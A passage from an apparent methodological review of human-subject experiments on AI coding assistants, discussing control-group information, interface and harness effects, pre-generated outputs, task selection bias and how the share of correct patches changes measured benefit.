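A language-model assistant can supply much more side information than a location, such as an explanation of an error message, the name of a library function or a summary of documentation. The researcher has to decide whether the control group can look these things up. Without web access, the control group has fewer resources than almost any working programmer, and the measured benefit of the assistant will include facts that a search would have found. With full access, someone may find the published fix. Eladawy and colleagues allowed the internet but blocked certain pages that show the bugs and their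 fixes. In a study of a language model, this precaution is reliable only for the control group, because the model may have learned the published fix in training.

Both groups can have access to the same material but still have different information. A programmer who is given the name of the faulty method doesn't have to work out the fault's location from failing tests. Similarly, an assistant that reads a whole project may mention a helper function in a file that the control group could have opened but had no reason to. To isolate the effect of the generated code, the researcher would have to tell the control group about the helper function too.

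The information available to the assistant may also differ between arms. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a proactive assistant, which offers suggestions before anyone asks. Each of 65 students used it for 20 minutes and an ordinary chatbot for 20 minutes, without access to outside resources. Both ran on GPT-4o. Students passed 12% to 18% more of the tests with the proactive assistant, depending on which of three versions they had.

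The instructions to participants show a second difference between the tools. Neither the ordinary chatbot nor the proactive assistant could see the task description. The proactive assistant could see the participant's code, the chat so far and any error messages when the code ran, but the ordinary chatbot couldn't see the code editor. Its users could paste their code into the chat, but they had to think of it and do it each time. One participant complained that the ordinary chatbot "didn't have any of the context". The gain of 12% to 18% therefore combines the effect of offering help unasked with the effect of seeing the code. Testing a chatbot that could read the editor but waited for a question would have separated these effects. Such tools existed, since Chen and colleagues mention that Cursor and GitHub Copilot had begun to build chat into the editor.

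The proactive assistant may also have worked as a reminder. The instructions told everyone to write test cases. On the tasks that involved building a small system, 13.3% did so with the ordinary chatbot and 33.3% with the proactive assistant, which the researchers had designed to suggest adding tests, among other things. A fixed message saying "remember to write tests" might have had the same effect on the control group.

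The groups can end up with different information by accident. *Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, 2026) compared Python's standard error messages with versions that a language model had rewritten in advance. Each of 103 participants tried to fix one of four short programs. Participants found the rewritten messages clearer but were not significantly better at fixing the bugs with them. For one program, the standard message pointed to the wrong line, while the rewritten ones named the right line and the cause. On that program, 3 of 9 people (33%) succeeded with the standard message and 11 of 17 (65%) with a rewritten one. On the other three programs, 18 of 26 (69%) succeeded with the standard message and 38 of 51 (75%) with a rewritten one. The larger gap could be chance (p is about 0.22), but it's what we would expect if people benefited more from the correct line than from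 the clearer wording. Adding the right line number to the standard message would have tested this.

Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, came closer to deliberately matching the groups' information. They randomly assigned programmers to work with or without language models, and gave both groups the same program prover, which checks code mathematically against a written specification. When a check failed, the prover identified the routine and the condition it might violate, so both groups knew roughly where the fault was. They could also check whether a fix met the specification, which removes most of the danger from plausible but wrong patches. In this small sample, the group without language models solved more tasks.

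Even here, the groups had equal information only at the start. A participant with a language model could paste in the prover's message and might get back the exact line, which the others had to find for themselves. The researcher can't prevent this with a live tool, because nobody knows before the session what it will reveal. If the outputs are generated in advance, the researcher can read them, list the facts they give away and tell the control group those facts.

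## How much of a tool's effect comes from its interface?

To measure an interface effect, a researcher gives everyone the same output and changes only how they request, read or insert it. In the earlier notation, the effect is Y₃ − Y₂. Few experiments achieve this, because a new interface usually adds information and, in a live tool, can also change the output.

### A debugging tool and a paper printout

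Two early experiments by Weiser and Lyle, which Parnin and Orso summarise, show how hard it is to separate a tool's effect from that of its interface. Both tested slicing, which starts from a variable with a wrong value and picks out every statement that could have affected it, so the programmer can ignore the rest of the program. In the first experiment, people who debugged a 100-line program with an interactive slicing tool did no better than people without it. In the second, people with a paper printout of the slices found some of the bugs faster than people without one.

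Weiser and Lyle changed three things at once, and any of them could explain the better result. They moved from screen to paper, cut the program to 25 lines, and replaced ordinary slicing with "dicing", which combines slices from failing and passing tests to leave fewer statements to read. The result therefore doesn't establish that slicing was useful all along and that a clumsy tool had hidden its value. To attribute the improvement to the use of paper, they would have needed another group that read the same statements from the same program on a screen.

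A later experiment by Kusumoto and colleagues, also in Parnin and Orso's summary, suggests that a tool's measured effect depends on program size. On programs of about 400 lines, three students with a slicing tool did not differ significantly from three without it. On programs of 25 to 52 lines, the two groups' fault-finding times differed significantly for some programs. Six participants are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result changed without a switch from screen to paper.

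### The same patches with and without a filter

Liang and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects when they tested InPaFer, the patch filter mentioned earlier. The programmer answers questions about how the program should behave, and InPaFer removes the patches that conflict with the answers. In one of their examples, a failing test executes a line that sets the result to zero under two wrong patches but not under a correct one. If the programmer answers that this line should not run, InPaFer removes both wrong patches.

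Thirty students, in three groups of ten, each had half an hour to fix each of four real Java bugs. For every bug, one group had no patches, one had a set of machine-generated patches, and one had the same patches in InPaFer, a tool for filtering them. Students fixed the bug in 24 of 40 sessions without patches, 28 of 40 with patches alone and 39 of 40 with InPaFer. Patches alone added 4 fixes, and the filter added 11 more. The gain of 4 could easily be chance (p is about 0.5), but the gain of 11 would be very unlikely by chance (p is about 0.0015) if the sessions were independent.

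The results for individual bugs are less consistent. Each number in the table is out of ten, and the letter shows which group of students worked in that condition.

| Bug | Patches supplied | No patches | Patches alone | Patches in InPaFer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26, of which 3 correct | 1 (A) | 9 (C) | 10 (B) |
| 2 | 48, of which 1 correct | 8 (B) | 6 (A) | 10 (C) |
| 3 | 8, none correct | 5 (A) | 8 (C) | 10 (B) |
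| 4 | 24, none correct | 10 (B) | 5 (A) | 9 (C) |
| All | | 24 | 28 | 39 |

Patches alone produced a net gain of 4 fixes, with 11 more on bugs 1 and 3 and 7 fewer on bugs 2 and 4. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the number and quality of the patches. Almost all the patches for bug 1 changed the faulty code, and those for bug 3 contained part of the fix. The patches for bug 2 changed many different places, and those for bug 4 were meaningless. If this explanation is right, the filter was useful largely because it protected people from bad patches. Six of the 11 additional fixes with the filter were on bugs 2 and 4, and these only brought the results back towards what students achieved without patches.

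Another possible explanation is that Group A was weaker or less prepared, which would account for some of the apparent benefit and harm of bare patches. Group A had the lowest score on every bug, with or without patches. Patches alone appeared to help on bugs 1 and 3, where Group A worked without them, and to hurt on bugs 2 and 4, where Group A had them. Liang and colleagues had balanced the groups by years of programming experience, but only Groups B and C practised on another bug beforehand, because only they were going to use InPaFer.

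The filter's result has the same problem. Eight of its 11 additional fixes come from comparing Group C with Group A. On bugs 1 and 3, where the comparison doesn't involve Group A, the filter raised the number of fixes only from 17 to the maximum of 20.

Wang and colleagues' later experiment makes a real benefit more likely. The same people worked both by hand and with InPaFer, so an unlucky division into groups can't explain the difference. The share who chose a correct patch rose from 71% to 93%, close to the rise from 70% to 98% that Liang and colleagues found. The 2019 study gave participants bare patch files, so it could not have shown this benefit.

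But InPaFer also gives programmers extra information by showing, for each patch, which lines the failing test ran before and after the change. Someone with only the patches would have to apply them one at a time and step through the program to learn this. Almost all the students who used InPaFer said that the questions about which lines should run had helped them most, and about a third found the view of the executed lines useful. The 11 additional fixes therefore reflect both the interface and the extra information. Liang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving another group the same patches with a plain list of the lines each one made the test run.

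### The same recordings in two viewers

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on AI agents, which leave long records of their reasoning, commands and files. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their own program for reading these records, also called AgentGUI, with the standard dashboard for Hermes, the open-source agent whose work they recorded. They generated four recordings in advance, two for each of two research tasks. Eight participants each read a recording of one task in AgentGUI and a recording of the other task in the dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each recording, such as how the agent had spent its time.

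Both viewers gave access to the same categories of information, and the questions included directions for finding it. The agent had finished its work before anyone opened a viewer, so the viewer could not affect what the agent did. Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that person its average would be about 84%.

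The difference in time is harder to dismiss. On questions about how the agent had divided its time, all eight people were faster with AgentGUI, by 59 seconds on average. On questions about the files it had produced, the average saving was 74 seconds. However, AgentGUI has a timeline and one-click file previews that suit these questions, which Zhao and colleagues wrote. Someone else's questions might have suited the dashboard better. Nobody had to judge whether the agent's work was correct or fix it, so the experiment shows that a good viewer makes facts easier to find, but not whether it leads to better programs.

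### Seeing a suggestion without being able to insert it

When GitHub Copilot displays a suggestion, a programmer can insert it with a single keystroke. *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot* (Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, 2024) separated the effect of seeing suggestions from the effect of being able to insert them this way. Twelve computer science undergraduates wrote Java interfaces, which are lists of named operations that a program must provide, and had to invent the names. Each student did one task with Copilot working normally, one with suggestions they could see but had to type out themselves, and one without Copilot. The researchers controlled which files were open, so that everyone with Copilot saw the same initial suggestions, and turned off the editor's ordinary autocomplete in all three conditions.

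The researchers used entropy, in bits, to measure how much people's names for the same thing varied. Four people worked on each task in each condition, so entropy could range from 0 bits, if all four chose the same name, to 2 bits, if all four chose different names. For example, when naming an interface that reads and writes data, all four people with the normal Copilot wrote `DataSource`, and so did all four who could only look at the suggestions. The four without Copilot wrote `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`.

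Across all the names, entropy was 1.04 bits higher without Copilot than with the normal version, and 0.90 bits higher than with the view-only version. Most of Copilot's influence therefore came from seeing the suggestion. The keystroke accounts for the other 0.15 bits (the mismatch is due to rounding), which is not a significant difference. The confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.36 bits, so the data are compatible both with no effect of the keystroke and with an effect about a third as large as Copilot's total influence.

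Being able to insert a suggested name with a keystroke may have had more effect on whether people reconsidered it. They replaced Copilot's suggestion 11% of the time when they could insert it and 20% of the time when they had to type it. Three participants said they could have improved on a suggestion but it "just wasn't worth the effort".

These results measure influence on names, and more predictable names are not necessarily worse. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most people with Copilot chose `Movable`. People without it produced both `Move`, which Lee and colleagues consider very bad, and `TakesSingleStep`, which they consider very good. In bug fixing, being able to insert a suggestion with a keystroke might matter even less, because a programmer who copies a correct fix by hand gets the same program. This experiment did not include bug fixing, but researchers could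 use the same three conditions to test this.

### Autocomplete and chat

Early studies of interfaces for language models often compared autocomplete with a chat window. Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, gave 24 programmers three short Python tasks, one with Copilot's autocomplete, one with a chatbot based on GPT-3 and one with only a web browser. The programmers were more satisfied with either assistant than with the browser alone, but not significantly more satisfied with one assistant than the other. However, the assistants also used different models (Copilot's was a relative of GPT-3 specialised in code), so a difference between the models could have offset a difference between the interfaces.

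*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared autocomplete with chat while reducing differences between the underlying models. Its 243 participants worked without AI help, with autocomplete or with chat. In each of three model families, autocomplete used a basic version that continues a piece of text, and chat used a version trained further for conversation. The two versions scored about the same on standard coding tests. Participants performed about equally well with autocomplete and chat from the same family, but rated chat as significantly more helpful.

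As the rating illustrates, people's opinion of an interface is poor evidence of its effect on their work. The similar performance is also hard to interpret, because the two interfaces gave their models different information. Neither included the task description unless the programmer typed it in. Autocomplete used the code on either side of the cursor. Chat users had to write out their questions, and some asked for a chat that would automatically include their code and the latest error message. Chat may have been the better interface, but its model had less information to work with.

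An interface also determines when people see a suggestion. Autocomplete showed one whenever the programmer stopped typing for two seconds, or on request. Participants were three to ten times more likely to accept suggestions they had requested. Much of this difference is probably because people ask when they need help, but some complained that frequent suggestions broke their train of thought. Good suggestions could be less useful if they appear at the wrong moment.

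### Two tools with the same model

Several recent studies compare two tools that run on the same model. A more capable model therefore can't explain why one tool does better, but the programmers may still see different code.

*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 programmers to do security-related tasks with two code completion assistants that used the same language model. The model writes code in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens. Ordinary assistants show only the finished result. HiLDe highlights the places where another choice would have changed the program significantly, and lists the alternatives with short explanations. The baseline assistant let people browse up to five complete suggestions.

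Participants' code had 31% fewer security vulnerabilities with HiLDe than with the baseline (an average of 2.67 against 3.89). With HiLDe, they also spent about twice as long considering a completion before accepting it (76 seconds against 36). The highlighting may have made them think harder.

From the logs, much of HiLDe's benefit seems to have come from the content it displayed. One task involved storing passwords, which a program should protect with a slow scrambling function so that a thief who steals the database can't quickly test millions of guesses. The baseline never showed its users a safe option. It suggested only SHA256, a fast function, and every solution written with it was insecure in this respect. HiLDe listed slow functions such as scrypt, with comments from a second language model explaining that they were stronger.

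HiLDe's worst result supports the same conclusion. In another task, the program had to refuse any file outside a certain folder. HiLDe's users often chose an alternative that caught the obvious attempts to escape the folder, but none used the function that also catches symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. One person using the baseline fixed the problem completely after consulting outside documentation. To isolate the interface's effect, Anaya González and colleagues could have given the baseline's users the same alternatives and comments as a plain list, without highlighting.

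HiLDe's users saw different code because the tool displayed more of the model's possible outputs. An interface can also change what the model generates. A model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including hidden instructions, files and earlier messages. The interface determines much of that text and affects what people type. Weber and colleagues had already made this point about autocomplete and chat, and it matters more for agents, which may read many files and run many commands before they answer.

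Tests of agents without human users show how much the output can vary when the model stays the same. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called a harness, which gives the model text and tools and keeps it working through a task. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness. One supplied the whole conversation in order, and the other shortened older results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent got stuck. When the model could read only about 20,000 tokens at a time, the second setting raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. According to *Harness or Model?* (2026), the change did almost nothing when the model had plenty of space.

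Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran the same models in three open-source harnesses. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. However, some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) analysed 11,700 agent runs and found that simple text-based aids to reasoning had little effect. In contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Different teams built the public harnesses, which differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the scores which difference mattered.

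A researcher can't correct for the harness by subtracting a standard amount. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared changing the harness with simply rerunning the agent, because an agent's results can vary even when nothing has changed. Some harnesses made a difference, but only with particular models, and the direction of the effect changed from one model to another. When two programming tools have different harnesses, a researcher can tell whether they produced equally good code only by examining the code.

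*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent tools by having 14 programmers add features to a website for managing conference papers. Each programmer did one task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and one with Aporia. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and keeps the answers in an editable list. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, "to isolate the effect of Aporia's interface", and had neutral names during the study.

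Afterwards, participants described from memory what their program did, and the researchers checked the descriptions against the code. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. Participants also made 13.5 times as many decisions in answer to a question from the tool when they used Aporia.

But Aporia differed from Claude Code in more than its display. It ran three copies of the agent: one to write questions, one to turn the answers into tests, and one to write the program, which Aporia then checked against the tests. The questions could have helped participants understand the code, and the tests could have made the code follow their wishes more closely. Either effect would make a participant's description more likely to match the code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open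 the PDF of a paper. A test could have caught this mismatch even if the participant understood the intended design perfectly. Having Claude Code ask the same questions in its ordinary chat and run the same tests would have shown what the list and buttons added.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 students to build a small web game with one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that could not see the student's code and had instructions to give only generic examples of at most five lines. Students with the agent did better on the first task but scored much lower on questions about their own code. The restricted chatbot suited the study's purpose, which was to compare delegating code with writing it. But the result can't show whether inserting code automatically is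 worse than displaying it in a chat window, because the chatbot never displayed the code that the agent inserted.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the tool the same in both groups. It randomly assigned 16 developers to use a coding agent with or without a panel that drew the project as a graph, with a card for each part and arrows between them. Developers with the panel could instruct the agent through the graph, but they sent 43 of their 47 requests through the ordinary chat. The panel therefore probably changed the agent's work less than Aporia's questions did.

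Everyone finished all three tasks. On questions about the features they had built, the median score out of 16 was 6.0 with the graph and 5.5 without it. The clearest difference was in pace. People without the graph took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while people with it took 0.4 minutes longer.

The graph also contained new information, because a second language model had written the descriptions of the parts and their connections. Each group earned 44 points on the questions about its own features. The graph group earned 37 for knowing how parts of the program were related and 7 for knowing exactly where code was, compared with 27 and 17 in the other group. With eight people in each group, this difference could be chance, but people may simply have learned what was on their screen. Presenting the same descriptions as plain text beside the chat would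 have shown whether the drawing mattered.

Every developer in that study finished every task, so no interface could have raised the success rate. As agents improve, more interface effects will have to show up in time or understanding. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) compared written instructions, direct manipulation (acting on visible objects) and a combination of the two. The sessions began in August 2025, and participants gave their written instructions to GitHub Copilot running GPT-5. The researchers speculate that with a newer coding agent, written instructions would have come closer to the other two methods in both completion rates and time. If so, part of the measured gap between the interfaces came from the assistant's limitations.

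## How are outputs generated and chosen before the experiment?

A researcher who generates the outputs in advance has to decide what to ask the model and which answers to show. These decisions can change the result as much as the choice of control group.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 125 students and professionals compare patches for four security flaws in open-source Java projects. For each flaw, participants saw one patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The preparation followed the usual steps:

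1. Choose the tasks. The researchers began with a public collection of flaws that come with tests to reproduce them, kept those confined to a single file, and drew from these at random.
2. Fix the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings. The prompt contained the faulty method, some surrounding code and a description of the flaw. The temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token, was 0.01, so that repeated requests would give almost the same patch.
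3. Draw several outputs for each task. The researchers made up to five attempts per flaw before moving on to another flaw.
4. Grade the outputs with tests that participants will not see. The researchers kept patches that compiled and passed the tests for the flaw, and checked by hand that each one could fix the flaw without changing what the program otherwise did.
5. Choose which outputs to show, by a rule set in advance. Here, the two patches for a flaw had to differ in what they did as well as in how they looked.
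6. Randomise the order. Some groups saw GPT-4o's patch on the left and others saw it on the right.
7. Present every output in the same neutral form. Participants saw screenshots with added lines in green and deleted lines in red, and at first nobody told them who had written the patches.
8. Archive the tasks, prompts, outputs and grades, including the outputs that nobody saw.

The prompt strongly influences what participants see. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts judged machine-written reviews of ten pieces of code. The prompt asked for fewer than 50 words and only for things to improve, so the model would probably have criticised good code too. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked ChatGPT for "a detailed code review". One comment described the logic as sound and then suggested explaining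 it better. The choice of prompt could therefore affect whether developers find the same model useful or tiresome.

It also matters whether the outputs are generated before or after bugs are added to the code. In *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025), 22 students repaired files that mostly contained comments written by language models. Each file had 22 versions with different comments, and no student saw two versions of the same file. The researchers generated the comments before they inserted the bugs, so the comments described what the code was supposed to do, and any mismatch between comment and code pointed to the bug. In ordinary maintenance, a model would read the faulty code and might describe the fault as if it were intended. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much such comments help with debugging.

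Participants should not see the grading tests, because they could run them to identify the wrong outputs. Hidden tests still miss some errors, so someone also has to read the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang wrote rules for labelling 90 patches for their study of AI code reviewers, *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026). Language-model agents applied the rules, each author checked 30 patches, and the first author decided on every proposed correction.

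Adding participants does not make up for having few tasks. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, good patches made a very large difference on the hardest bug and none on the easiest. Iannone's experiment used only four flaws, so a different selection could have given a different result.

### Making the output better or worse

Researchers can vary the quality of the output to learn how good it has to be. In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) had 32 software engineers at IBM translate two data structures from Java to Python. The engineers had 30 minutes for each, which was too short to finish. For one they had only the Java code, and for the other they also had translations by TransCoder, a model that converts code between programming languages. Each engineer received one translation or five, of either better or worse quality.

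TransCoder could not translate a whole class at once, so the researchers gave it one method at a time and cleaned up the results by hand. They used its normal settings for the better translations. For the worse ones, they made it discard the most likely tokens at each step. To measure quality, they corrected each file until it passed their tests and counted the errors they had to fix. The better translations had 0.27 errors per line and the worse ones had 0.47.

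| | Errors per line | Methods that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers without AI | 0.63 | 31.4% |
| Engineers with AI | 0.31 | 50.9% |
| TransCoder's translations, unedited | 0.37 | 47.1% |

The engineers made far fewer errors with the translations, but handing in an average translation unchanged would have achieved about four-fifths of that reduction. Of the 32 engineers, 17 finished with fewer errors than the best translation they had received, and 9 with more errors than the worst.

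The time limit also favoured the engineers with translations. Missing methods and documentation counted as errors, and engineers who began with an empty file had less time to write them. The engineers with AI made more mistakes translating individual statements (about 280 against 110), probably because their files contained more translated code. However, the researchers left out the unaided results of two engineers who gave up, which makes the unaided group look better than it was.

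Engineers given the better translations finished with 0.22 errors per line, compared with 0.40 for those given the worse ones. Having five translations instead of one did not significantly change the error rate, but engineers found it more frustrating (9.1 against 4.9 on a 20-point scale), and 9 of the 16 given five said that was too many. Cambronero and colleagues also supplied five patches per bug, so some of their participants may have found choosing among them burdensome.

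Forcing a model to choose unlikely tokens may not imitate a weaker model well. One of the worse translations used a class called `Value` that did not exist, an error that is easy to notice when the code runs. A weaker model working normally might make subtler mistakes, which could do more harm.

Tufano and colleagues instead simulated a perfect tool. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to faulty logic, in short Java and Python programs, and 29 developers reviewed the programs. Most developers reviewed three: one without help, one with a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and one with a "comprehensive" review that named every planted problem. The researchers wrote the comprehensive reviews and had ChatGPT rephrase them, but told participants that the reviews were generated automatically. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

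| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews did not help developers find more of the planted problems. The reviews already included 42% of these problems on average, so developers who started from the reviews added few of their own. These developers seem to have looked mainly where ChatGPT pointed. Their reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. The other problems that ChatGPT raised were also less serious than the planted ones, averaging 1.6 on a three-point severity scale, compared with 2.2. The differences in time and confidence were not significant.

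The comprehensive review shows the most a reviewing tool could contribute on these programs. But every comment in it was correct, so a developer who accepted them all without reading the code would have found every planted problem. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people checked the comments or accepted them on trust. Including a few false comments would have made it possible to tell.

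A strength of the ChatGPT condition is that its reviews are probably close to what a developer who asked once with the same prompt would have received in 2024, although there were only twelve of them. Tufano and colleagues describe no selection among ChatGPT's answers, and the reviews varied widely, from no reported problems in one program to 14 in another.

### Fixed suggestions in an interactive tool

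Participants can interact with a tool even if the researcher has generated all its outputs beforehand. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) pre-generated the outputs of TiCoder, which uses the programmer's answers to questions to eliminate wrong suggestions. In one example, a function should accept only two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and the programmer is asked whether it should accept `aa_bb_cc`. If the programmer answers no, TiCoder removes the suggestions that accept it.

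Fifteen programmers each did three short Python tasks in an online survey that behaved like an assistant. For one task, it only showed five code suggestions. For another, it first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass. For the remaining task, it asked what result each test should give. The researchers had chosen the prompt for each task, so everyone started it with the same five suggestions. Participants could run the code but not edit it, because the experiment was about judging code, not repairing it.

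In the researchers' statistical analysis, people identified the right answer 40% of the time when they saw all five suggestions, 84% when they were first asked to judge tests, and 64% when they were first asked to supply the tests' results. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was significant. Both kinds of question also made the task less mentally taxing without slowing people down. Since the suggestions were the same, the improvement came from the questions, the tests they contained and the shorter list. Showing the two tests to the people who saw all five suggestions would have further narrowed down the cause.

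To get varied suggestions, Fakhoury and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output much more random than a temperature of 0.01 does. For each task, they picked four wrong programs from this output and added the reference solution from the task's benchmark. Because the only correct suggestion came from a different source than the wrong ones, people might have recognised it by its style. This would have helped them in all three conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between conditions.

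The choice of tests is a bigger problem for judging how useful TiCoder is in practice. The researchers chose tests so that correct answers would always eliminate one or two of the five suggestions, but in ordinary use a question might eliminate none. They addressed this separately by simulating users who always answered correctly, on all 427 tasks in the benchmark. One question about whether a test should pass raised the share of tasks on which GPT-3.5-turbo's top suggestion was correct from 62% to 75%. The simulation estimates how often the questions help, which complements the experiment's estimate of how much people benefit when they do.

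### From 395 bugs to nine

Choosing tasks for their suitable outputs causes selection bias, since the chosen tasks differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Eladawy and colleagues started from the 395 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection from open-source Java projects. At least one of three repair tools had produced a patch for 119 of them, but only 15 had both a correct patch and a deceptive one. Comparing the correct patches with the developers' own fixes cut the list to nine, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers wanted the two to match or differ. They then replaced one bug that was hard to run on modern hardware. The final nine also had to be fixable in one place and take between one minute and half an hour.

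The filter has a good purpose. Because every bug had both kinds of patch, the difference between people with correct patches and people with deceptive ones cannot come from a difference between the bugs. But it makes the nine bugs unusual in at least two ways:

- Each had a correct machine-made patch, so it was within reach of repair tools that could make only small changes. Bugs that need a redesign are missing, and patches for those would be harder to check.
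- Each had a deceptive patch, which can exist only where the project's tests have a gap. People who relied on the tests were in more danger than they would have been in a well-tested program.

The results also exclude bugs for which the tools produced no patch. In this experiment, correct patches raised the success rate by 60 percentage points. The tools produced patches for 119 of the 395 bugs. Even if each of those bugs had a correct patch that raised its success rate by as much, the average gain across all 395 would be only 18 points.

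Iannone and colleagues' rule of five attempts also filtered which flaws were used. At a temperature of 0.01, five patches for the same flaw would probably be very similar, so a flaw that either model failed to fix on the first attempt would usually be dropped. Both models could fix the remaining flaws, and participants chose between two patches that the researchers believed to be correct. The experiment can therefore show which working patches people prefer, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

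Wrong outputs become scarce as models improve, so a researcher who needs wrong code has to set harder tasks, use a weaker model or plant the errors. Planted errors are convenient, but people may find them easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so a researcher needs to know how responses to the two compare before substituting one for the other. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) makes this comparison for students working with AI-written code.

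### How often does the output have to be right?

Most experiments show good and bad outputs in proportions that the researchers chose. This is sensible because bad outputs may be too rare to study otherwise. If 8% of a tool's patches were wrong and 40 people saw three patches each, only about ten of the 120 patches would be wrong. But the average result then applies only to a tool with the chosen proportions. To estimate the effect of another tool, the researcher has to reweight the results to match that tool's proportions.

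Suppose that a share *g* of a tool's outputs are good. If people succeed at rate *H* with a good output and *L* with a bad one, their overall success rate is:

*gH* + (1 − *g*)*L*

The tool breaks even when this equals *C*, the control group's success rate. Solving for *g* gives:

*g* = (*C* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, the success rates were 71% with high-quality patches, 33% with low-quality ones and 48% in the control group. People given a mix of the two would therefore match the control group if about 39% of the patches were good, which is (48 − 33) / (71 − 33). If only 20% were good, their success rate would be 41%, below the control group's. If 90% were good, it would be 67%.

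The 39% figure is very uncertain. Given the number of submissions, its 95% confidence interval runs from under 10% to nearly 70%. "High-quality" also did not mean correct, so we can't compare 39% with the share of correct patches from a new model.

Eladawy and colleagues did label patches by correctness. Their results imply that about 22% of patches must be correct for developers to produce as many correct fixes with suggestions as without them. This break-even share is much higher if the aim is to avoid wrong fixes that pass the tests, which a team might not notice until much later. Developers submitted such fixes in 15% of attempts without a suggestion, 67.5% with a deceptive patch and none with a correct machine-made patch. To keep the overall rate at or below 15%, at least 78% of the patches must be correct. A tool that was right half the time would therefore produce more correct fixes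 than no tool, but also more than twice as many wrong fixes that pass the tests.

To apply these results to a current model, a researcher would have it generate patches for a representative sample of bugs, keep the patches that pass the available tests, and check how many are correct using hidden tests and careful reading. If 7.8% of the kept patches were incorrect, as on SWE-bench Verified, Eladawy's results predict that developers given a suggestion would succeed 92% of the time, compared with 38% without one, and would submit a wrong fix that passes the tests 5% of the time, compared with 15%.

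This prediction assumes that the new bugs are about as hard as the old ones, that the new errors are about as easy to spot, and that people trust the patches equally whatever the tool's record. The last assumption is doubtful, because people may stop checking after a run of correct patches and so miss more of the wrong ones, or start to ignore good patches after seeing many bad ones.

The mix of good and bad outputs in the original experiments could affect how much participants trusted them. The 44 graduate students in Tao's experiment each worked under one condition throughout, so those given low-quality patches saw only those and could learn to be suspicious. Someone who received one bad patch after several good ones would have had less warning, and might have done worse than the reported 33%. In Eladawy's experiment, each developer received two correct suggestions and one deceptive one.

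The assumption about excessive trust has little effect on the average success rate predicted for a reliable tool. If 92.2% of patches are correct, assuming that nobody recovers from a deceptive patch lowers the predicted rate only from 92% to 90%. If 60% are correct, the same assumption lowers it from 67% to 59%. An experiment could test the assumption by giving one group mostly correct patches and another group many wrong ones, then showing both the same deceptive patch.

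### When the model is out of date

Fixed outputs make an experiment easy to extend and repeat. Iannone and colleagues showed the same eight patches to students in May 2025, September 2025 and January 2026. Had they used a live tool, updates between sessions could have given each group a different assistant. Tufano and colleagues published all 24 reviews they supplied to participants, so another team can run the same comparison with other developers.

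When a company withdraws a model, the prompt and the model's name are no longer enough to reproduce its outputs, and the archive is the only source of them. Fakhoury and colleagues mention that OpenAI ended public access to code-davinci-002, one of the models in their simulation, in March 2023, although researchers could still request it.

But the results of an experiment with fixed outputs apply only to the models that produced them. By the time Iannone and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026, newer models had overtaken both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reweighting can correct for a lower error rate, but not for a change in the kind of error. TransCoder, for example, sometimes produced code that made no sense. If a newer model's mistakes are mostly plausible misinterpretations of what the user wanted, people will miss more of them, and the old value of *L* will be too high.

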